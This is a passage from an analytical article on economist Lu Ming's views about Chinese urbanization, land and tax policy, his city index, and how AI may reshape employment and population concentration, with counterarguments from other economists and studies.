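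Liu Shouying, an economist at Renmin University, puts more emphasis on the smaller places around a big city. In a July 2026 interview with the business news outlet Yicai, he described a metropolitan area as a continuum of villages, towns, county towns, large cities and megacities, with the county town as its "waist". Villagers often settle in the county town first, and he expects migrants who return from the cities to live there and send their children to its schools. He therefore wants planning, land and financial policy to support the whole continuum.

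Like Lu, Liu wants migrants to have the same rights as locals and sees no point in giving land quotas to places that cannot grow. They differ on what has gone wrong with land allocation. Liu said that past policy had allocated land mainly to large cities and megacities, and that villages, towns and counties joining the continuum still needed a fair amount. In Lu's data, the supply of new land shifted after 2003 toward inland regions and smaller cities. Both could be partly right, since big cities may have received most of the land over several decades even as their share of each year's new supply fell.

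Dang Guoying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also thinks that small towns are too weak. In *影响中国经济长期发展的三个短板因素* (2023), he listed market towns, farming and the form of housing as three weaknesses in the economy, and blamed government land planning for all of them. Dang and Lu would both leave more decisions about land to markets, but Dang expects this to strengthen small towns, while Lu expects most growth to go to big cities and their surroundings.

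Lu's position allows for growth in some county towns. In his *Time Weekly* interview, he said that small cities closely tied to a big one are among the places that gain people. In his 2019 article, he repeated that central transfers to places that lose people should go to public services, and added that they should also fund the infrastructure that local industries such as farming or tourism need.

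Some evidence suggests that a large city helps the countryside around it. Qin Meng, Liu Xiuyan and Hu Xiaonan found in *区域中心城市规模、市场一体化与城乡收入差距* (2025) that the growth of provincial capitals raised rural incomes and narrowed the urban-rural income gap elsewhere in the province. The gap narrowed more in prefectures that were already richer, better educated or better connected, so poor and remote counties, where people most need an alternative to leaving, may benefit least.

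### Taxes, services and factories

City centers depend on services, and Lu thinks that China's tax system discourages local governments from developing them. In his August 2026 essay, he noted that value-added tax is generally 13 percent on goods, 6 percent on most services and 9 percent on some, such as transport and construction. The tax also goes to the place where production happens. At the 13 and 6 percent rates, a factory that adds 100 million yuan of value would bring in 13 million yuan of tax, and a service firm that adds as much value would bring in 6 million, before the central government takes its share.

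The lower rate helps service firms and their customers, but it means local governments collect less tax from these firms. Lu argued that local governments therefore spend on industrial parks and subsidies for manufacturers. Factories also raise GDP quickly, because they need heavy investment and can sell worldwide. Banks prefer them too, because their buildings and machines can serve as collateral. The essay does not estimate how much of the shortfall in services is due to tax rather than these other causes.

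Lu also described obstacles for consumers. Employees of Chinese firms worked an average of 48.6 hours a week in 2025, which left them little time for services they have to use in person. His team used daily data from a large internet platform to study the autumn school holidays that Zhejiang and Sichuan introduced that year. Spending on services rose by about 12 percent within people's home cities and by about 92 percent on trips to other cities. Some of the travel during this extra free time may have replaced trips people would have made later.

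Services made up 46.1 percent of Chinese consumption, which Lu considered low for the country's stage of development. Some economists reply that services in China are cheap, so spending figures understate how much people consume. Lu accepted that prices were low but attributed this to the low pay of service workers. He added that low pay also made manufactured goods cheap, but China could export its surplus goods, unlike most services.

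Lu's remedy is to change local governments' sources of revenue. In the *Time Weekly* interview, he proposed introducing a property tax when the housing market next recovers. He would also extend the consumption tax, which now covers a narrow range of goods, and collect it where people buy instead of where firms produce. He would cut value-added tax to keep the total tax burden stable. Cities would then have more reason to attract residents and improve daily life. Places losing residents would gain little from either tax, and Lu expects them to depend heavily on transfers from higher levels of government.

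Lu, Zhong Shihu and Lei Zhenhuan made a broader version of this argument in *激励与协调* (2026). They argued that local governments pursue short-term, local growth because the system makes it rational, not because officials carry out central policy badly. They proposed judging different regions by different standards, along with tax reform and stronger oversight. They acknowledged that any such system would be hard to run because the central government lacks information about local conditions.

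### An index of cities

On July 31, 2026, Lu's team released an index that measures cities by more than GDP, based on the goals of a national conference on urban policy held a year earlier. According to *China Science Daily* (2026), the index has seven dimensions: the city's place in the wider urban system, innovation, livability, beauty, resilience, civility and smart government. The data includes vehicle and freight movements, internet platforms and calls to government hotlines. For smart government, the team looked at how well the hotlines handled complaints and at online reports of flooding, water cuts and power cuts.

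The team first put all the indicators on a common scale and then set their weights by the entropy method, which gives more weight to indicators that vary more between cities. In the standard version, p is a city's share of the total score on an indicator and n is the number of cities:

entropy = −(1 / ln n) × the sum of p ln p over all cities

weight = (1 − entropy) / the sum of (1 − entropy) over all indicators

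An indicator gets no weight if every city has the same score (an entropy of 1) and the most weight if one city has the whole total (an entropy of 0). Lu said that this avoids subjective weights, but an indicator can be important even if it varies little between cities. If nearly every city had safe tap water, water safety would hardly count, however much residents cared about it. Lu acknowledged that the choice of indicators is still a judgment.

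Scores were highest in the southeast and along the coast and the Yangtze. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen formed the top tier. The second tier included Chengdu, Chongqing, Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Wuhan. Shanghai ranked first for civility, but its dense population and infrastructure put more strain on its resilience. Some smaller cities did well on beauty and resilience.

The overall score tended to rise with a city's size, economy and inflow of people, although cities of similar size differed considerably. Lu took this as a sign that people move to better cities. New residents also bring businesses and tax revenue, however, which could in turn raise a city's score. Lu warned against using the index as a league table, because cities with different ranks can be only 0.001 points apart. He presented it as a way for each city to find its weaknesses. The team plans to update the index about every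 two years.

### Advisory posts and influence

Lu has advised governments and development banks for much of his career. His curriculum vitae, updated in December 2024, lists these roles:

- World Bank consultant, 2007 to 2008
- Asian Development Bank consultant, from February 2009
- Member of the Shanghai committee of the CPPCC, January 2013 to January 2023
- Member of the national CPPCC, from March 2023
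- Member of the expert committee for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, from August 2024
- Member of the Shanghai Party committee's decision-making advisory committee, from August 2024

The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, also commissioned studies from him. A 2016 project dealt with regional development and the risk of growth stalling at middle income. One 2019 project examined the layout of regional economies, and another examined how central cities and city clusters could support more people and economic activity. In 2021 he reviewed new trends in regional economics for the agency.

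The second 2019 study was close to Lu's main argument. These posts are evidence that officials wanted to hear from him, but not that his advice changed a decision. His staff profile at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Ming LU*, does credit his research with "an important impact" on reforms of urbanization, hukou, land and regional development, but it does not connect any particular reform to his work.

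Some later policies moved closer to Lu's views, including the 2020 call to explore trading land quotas nationally and the 2024 pledge to provide services where people live. But other economists had also called for hukou reform, and the government had its own reasons to act. Lu and Liu Shouying both sit on the five-year plan committee, so membership does not show whose view prevailed. Lu still saw considerable resistance. In *Mindset and Chinese Economic Transition* (2024), he argued that ingrained ways of thinking caused many of the difficulties in carrying out regional policy.

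## Lu's view of artificial intelligence, jobs and cities

Lu concluded that artificial intelligence (AI) will draw even more people to the coast, to big cities and to city centers. He made this argument in *AI时代的新型城镇化与政府的角色* (2026), which the journal *Research in Government and Economics* published in June. He also considered whether AI might let people do big-city jobs from anywhere. His case for big cities assumes that they will keep offering more and better jobs than other places, so if people could do those jobs from anywhere, there would be less reason to settle millions of migrants in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

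### Whether distance is disappearing

The article opposes a popular claim that "distance is disappearing". According to this claim, remote work, digital business and automated production give people and firms less reason to be close together, so both will spread out to smaller cities. Lu accepts that if this were true, it would undermine much of his advice. Governments would have to ask whether large cities still needed more public services and subsidized housing, and whether renewing city centers still made sense.

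Lu begins with jobs because he thinks they largely determine where people live. Housing, schools and social life also matter, but in his account they depend on employment and income. On this view, AI can change where people live only by changing which jobs exist and where they are. If AI mostly replaced workers within each industry and left the industries where they were, he would expect little effect on migration.

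Between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, people concentrated even within shrinking areas. Harbin, in the northeast, lost population overall while its central districts grew. Lu expects this to continue because knowledge and service industries rely on specialized workers and face-to-face contact. He cites his own 2022 work for this point, so he has applied his existing view of cities to AI unchanged. But the census figures predate the spread of chatbots, and his forecast depends on how AI affects employment.

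### Four effects on employment

Lu distinguishes four ways in which AI affects jobs.

| Effect | How it works | Lu's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Machines take over tasks that people did | Programming, financial analysis, quality control |
| Creation | AI needs people to build and maintain it, and makes new activities possible | Data labeling, robot maintenance, deep-sea work |
| Complementarity | AI does the standard part of a job and people do the rest | AI makes a first reading of medical scans, while doctors operate and talk to patients |
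| Income | Higher productivity raises incomes, so people buy more | New consumer demand and the jobs that serve it |

The income effect can also work in reverse. If substitution is much stronger than creation and complementarity, people lose jobs and income and spend less, which puts other people out of work. Lu therefore makes no firm prediction about total employment, which he thinks will also depend on education and policy.

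Economists often use a similar framework that breaks production into tasks. Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun reviewed it in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究* (2026) and concluded that it cannot fully explain how AI changes employment, the demand for skills and the distribution of income. They want models that also include the decisions of firms, workers and families. Their criticism applies to Lu's list too, because the list identifies forces without showing which is strongest.

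Lu cites Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) as evidence of substitution. They studied résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and identified firms adopting generative AI by their job advertisements for people to introduce it. From early 2023, junior employment fell at these firms relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer people. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they had hired before, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

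Lu also cites research on China by Zhang Dandan and colleagues (2025), which found that labor demand and wages grew more slowly in industries where language models could do more of the work. It also found that, within the same occupation, incomes grew faster for people who were good at using AI tools than for those who did not use them. Some of that advantage may reflect ability, since capable workers may take up new tools sooner.

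So far the job losses are small relative to total employment. Mark Pearson of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries at an October 2026 panel in Shanghai, which Sina Finance reported in *当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026). Of the firms using AI, 11 percent had reduced their workforce, and 9 percent of those, or about 1 percent of all AI-using firms, gave AI as the reason. Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the same panel that hiring data already showed some effects. He suspected that many employers were neither dismissing nor hiring people while they waited to see what AI could do.

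### Which tasks machines can learn

Lu judges whether AI can replace people at a task by whether the task can be codified. Codifiable tasks have clear rules and a stable process, and a machine can learn them through repeated training on data. Tasks that require complex communication, emotional understanding or improvisation are harder to automate. By this standard, some highly trained workers are more exposed to automation than some workers with less technical skill. Lu considers programming and technical analysis to be at high risk, and negotiation, design and organizing people to be at lower risk.

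Lu applies the test to whole industries. Factory work is highly standardized, and he dates the decline in China's manufacturing employment to about 2015, when industrial robots were spreading quickly. This decline began long before today's AI, so it is better evidence about robots than about language models. In services, Lu expects some call center workers, drivers and clerks to lose their jobs. But many service workers switch between infrequent tasks while dealing with customers, and he expects AI to help these workers more than it replaces them.

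According to the article's English abstract, titled *New-Type Urbanization in the AI Era and the Role of Government*, services will become the main source of new jobs, and workers will need social skills, experience of city life and the ability to work with AI. The abstract adds that the population will concentrate further because services do best where many people live close together. Peng Chong and Lu noted in *Consumption gives a new face to urban development* (2026) that services already made up 59.5 percent of China's GDP in the first half of 2026. Lu's article still describes that share as low for the country.

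AI's ability to persuade people is a problem for the test because it shows that an ability can be hard to put into rules and still be easy to automate. Few people could write down the rules for changing someone's mind, but language models learned to persuade from examples. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

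Lu could reply that persuasion turned out to be codifiable, because his definition includes anything a machine can learn from data. But then nobody can tell which abilities are safe until someone has tried to train machines in them. The finding is most relevant to sales, fundraising and negotiation, and it also weakens his example of lawyers, whom he expects to keep arguing cases in court. It matters less for work that requires a human body, or for services where customers want a person to be present or responsible.

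### The "last moat"

On September 9, 2026, Lu spoke about jobs at the Inclusion conference, a technology event in Shanghai. According to Pan Yichun's report *AI会抢走我们的工作吗？* (2026) in the *Beijing News*, he said that AI would replace abilities, not employment or occupations. He contrasted "machine abilities" (机能), which are standardized and repetitive, with "human abilities" (人能) such as empathy, organization, taste and judgments of value. In his view, machines would take over parts of a job and people would do the rest.

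An occupation can survive this process and still lose many of its workers. Suppose AI takes over half the work of ten accountants. If customers want no more accounting than before, five can do the rest. All ten keep their jobs only if demand doubles, for instance because accounting becomes cheaper. Lu's distinction between abilities and occupations therefore leaves open how many people will have work.

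Lu presented his view as a response to Elon Musk's November 2025 prediction that AI and robots would make work optional within 10 to 20 years. Lu called services humanity's "last moat", partly because of cost. He argued that sweeping and carrying are frequent, standardized tasks, so a machine that does them soon pays for itself. Restaurants and homes for the elderly have many irregular needs, and each ability added to a machine raises its cost.

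Suppose adding one ability to a robot costs 100,000 yuan, and each use then costs 5 yuan. A person charges 50 yuan for the same job, so the robot saves 45 yuan each time and has to do the job about 2,200 times to recover the initial expense. In a home for the elderly that needs the job done twice a month, that would take more than 90 years.

The result is very different if the developer can copy the ability to other robots at little cost. In 1,000 such homes, the job comes up 24,000 times a year, and the developer recovers the expense in about five weeks. Lu's article describes how online platforms make unusual services profitable by bringing together scattered customers. Robot makers could make rare tasks profitable in the same way, so his cost argument is strongest where each workplace needs its own expensive adaptation.

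Some recent robots need less adaptation. A promotional article on the finance site JRJ about the conference, *2026外滩大会聚焦AI新经济，AI由工具转向服务者，健康出行就业等体验更普惠* (2026), describes robots that pick out medicines in Shanghai pharmacies. They work in aisles 80 centimeters wide, and shops don't have to rearrange their shelves. The same software can run robots of different shapes, including ones that sort parcels. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

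The Mercedes-Benz result fits Lu's expectation that machines will take over factory work, although a general-purpose robot could eventually do service work too. A failure rate of one in 25 may be tolerable when packing parts, but not when lifting a frail patient. At another session of the conference, which Yicai covered in *AI浪潮下的智能替代与螺旋上升* (2026), Hu Haojie, the head of a robotics company, said that nannies and cleaners were hard to replace because their work is unpredictable. This supports Lu's broader point about irregular work. Lu had used sweeping as an example of an easily automated task, but sweeping an open floor is much more regular than cleaning a family's home.

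### Speed and wages

At Lu's forum, Xing Ziqiang, Morgan Stanley's chief economist for China, raised the concern that even if services eventually provide enough jobs, people may lose their old jobs before they can train for new ones. Steam power and electricity took decades to spread, which gave the labor market two or three generations to adjust. Xing thought AI might spread in about ten years and that entry-level jobs could disappear first. Lu's main answer was that unemployment insurance should support people through the transition. Insurance would replace some of their income, but it wouldn't give young people the experience they used to get in junior jobs.

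Huang Yiping, dean of Peking University's National School of Development, was more concerned about pay. Ziniu News reported in *AI新经济开始了？* (2026) that he drew a comparison with the "Engels pause", a long period after the first industrial revolution when output grew quickly but wages stagnated. If AI increases what the economy can produce while more of the income goes to owners of capital, households may not be able to buy the extra output. Huang thought this weak demand could last.

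Huang's warning applies to Lu's hopes for services. Restaurants, clinics and theaters can hire more people only if customers have money and time to spend. If workers displaced from factories and offices compete for these service jobs, employment could grow while pay stays low. Lu's account of the income effect allows for falling demand, but neither the codification test nor the cost argument shows that demand won't fall.

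Cai Fang has a related concern about productivity. In *拥抱人工智能须投资于人* (2026), he calculated that in 2005 a worker in industry and construction produced 2.8 times as much as one in services. From 2005 to 2024, output per worker grew 6.6 percent a year in industry and construction and 6.0 percent in services. At those rates, the ratio would have reached about 3.1 by 2024. But employment grew 2.3 percent a year in services and only 1.0 percent in industry and construction.

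Moving workers into services can therefore hold back average productivity even while AI raises it in each industry. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because factories use more machinery per worker and low prices reduce the measured output of services. Cai also fears that AI will push people out of relatively good jobs and leave them only worse ones. Lu describes the change as workers moving toward what humans do best, but many of them could still earn less.

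### Evidence on industries and cities

*人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置？* (2025), by Chen Ying, Chen Ziqi and Gong Xiyan, found that AI pilot zones in China led workers to move from services into manufacturing, the opposite direction from the one Lu predicts. The effect was stronger among young people, those with good digital skills and those in services for businesses. The researchers used a national household survey that covered 2016 to 2022 and treated the government's choice of cities for the zones as a natural experiment, comparing workers with and without the policy.

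The survey ended before most firms had used language models, and a policy to promote AI may have created factory jobs in the chosen cities, so the finding doesn't refute Lu's longer-term forecast. But it shows that AI development can also make manufacturing more attractive to workers, a possibility Lu gives little attention in his account of shrinking factory employment.

Research on wages gives more support to his view of cities. Workers usually earn more in larger cities. In *人工智能、劳动力任务类型与城市规模工资溢价* (2023), Li Jing, Yan Yueqi and Pan Liqun used a survey of Chinese workers to study how AI changes this advantage. They found that AI increased it for people in non-routine jobs relative to those in routine ones. Non-routine workers benefited more from learning from others and from finding jobs that suited them. This result is less encouraging for routine workers, although Lu's earlier study of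 city size and employment found that the least skilled gained most from living in a large city.

Yang Shilin and Huang Jingnan found that AI also brought factories closer together. In *人工智能技术应用背景下的城市制造业空间演变*, they followed manufacturers in Dongguan, a factory city in southern China, from 2009 to 2019. Firms that used AI increasingly gathered around research centers, and other firms moved near them. The study covers where firms locate within one city, so it provides little evidence about whether people will leave smaller cities.

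Goff, who writes a literature review on scaling in human societies, predicts that AI will disperse cities because it will take over the most important ways people in cities learn from one another. A young engineer who can get expert advice from an AI system has less need to live near experienced engineers. Goff and Lu disagree about how much of the knowledge people gain in cities depends on meeting in person.

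Lu's argument about services could still hold if Goff is right about knowledge, but it would be weaker. Many services locate where people already live instead of attracting them. Care workers are needed wherever old people live, including in towns that are losing population. A shift to services favors big cities only when the services need a large market, as specialist hospitals and theaters do, or when other work keeps enough customers there.

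### Schooling, insurance and settlement

In an August 2026 essay, *AI时代的治理转型*, Lu describes two national strategies for AI. A government can let markets spread AI freely and later compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, or it can make AI easy to use from the start so that more workers share in the gains. Lu prefers the second strategy, carried out through public spending and support for open-source AI, and thinks China is closer to it. He also wants government departments to share data, because both they and private companies tend to guard it.

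Wider access helps most when AI complements a worker. Lu proposes changing unemployment insurance to help people whom AI replaces. He says the present system works more like poverty relief, because benefits depend little on what a person has paid in. A well-paid professional who loses a job to AI therefore gets little protection. Lu would link benefits more closely to contributions, with a cap to control spending.

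This would suit experienced professionals better than the young people in the studies he cites. A graduate who has never been hired has paid no contributions, so would receive nothing under a purely contributory scheme. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), Cai Fang proposed that China move from benefits for selected groups toward a system that covers everyone. Cai's 2026 article suggested developing the country's minimum living allowance toward a universal basic income. This would reach people without a work history, but it would need more public money. The two proposals could work together, with a basic benefit for everyone and additional insurance for those who contribute.

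Flexible workers, who have no long-term employer, often stay out of pension schemes. Lu blames this partly on the difficulty of transferring accounts between regions. People who don't expect to settle where they work also have little reason to join a local scheme. He therefore emphasizes letting workers carry their rights anywhere in the country more than raising contributions. For these workers, he argues, stability means being able to keep earning across different platforms and projects.

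Lu wants schools to put less emphasis on standardized knowledge and more on communication, emotional understanding, organizing problems and working with AI. Shen Yan, another speaker at the September forum, cautioned that broad knowledge and creativity do not conflict. People also need to know a subject to notice when an AI system is wrong about it. The research on persuasion also gives reason to doubt that communication skills will protect workers whose jobs a machine can do by text or telephone.

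Lu sees settling migrants in cities as part of the same preparation. He argues that children who move to cities earlier get an urban education and become familiar with the city life that service workers need to understand. This gives cities an economic reason to admit migrant families, in addition to fairness. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai also recommends hukou reform and better welfare to help people cope with jobs lost to AI.

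The changes Lu expects could leave small cities that depend on factories with fewer jobs and less revenue for public services. This gives him another reason to favor directing transfers to those services. He would also group shops, cultural venues and community services in the centers of small cities and suburbs, because these places are too sparsely populated to support them everywhere.

In November 2026, at the annual conference of China's charitable foundations in the northwestern city of Yinchuan, Lu spoke about children in places that people are leaving. According to Caixin's *陆铭：AI时代，教育和社保需要满足新需求* (2026), he said education and charity should meet children's present needs while preparing them for a future with more jobs in services and cities. He also asked governments and charities to help migrant families settle, become part of their communities and get social insurance that suits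 their work.
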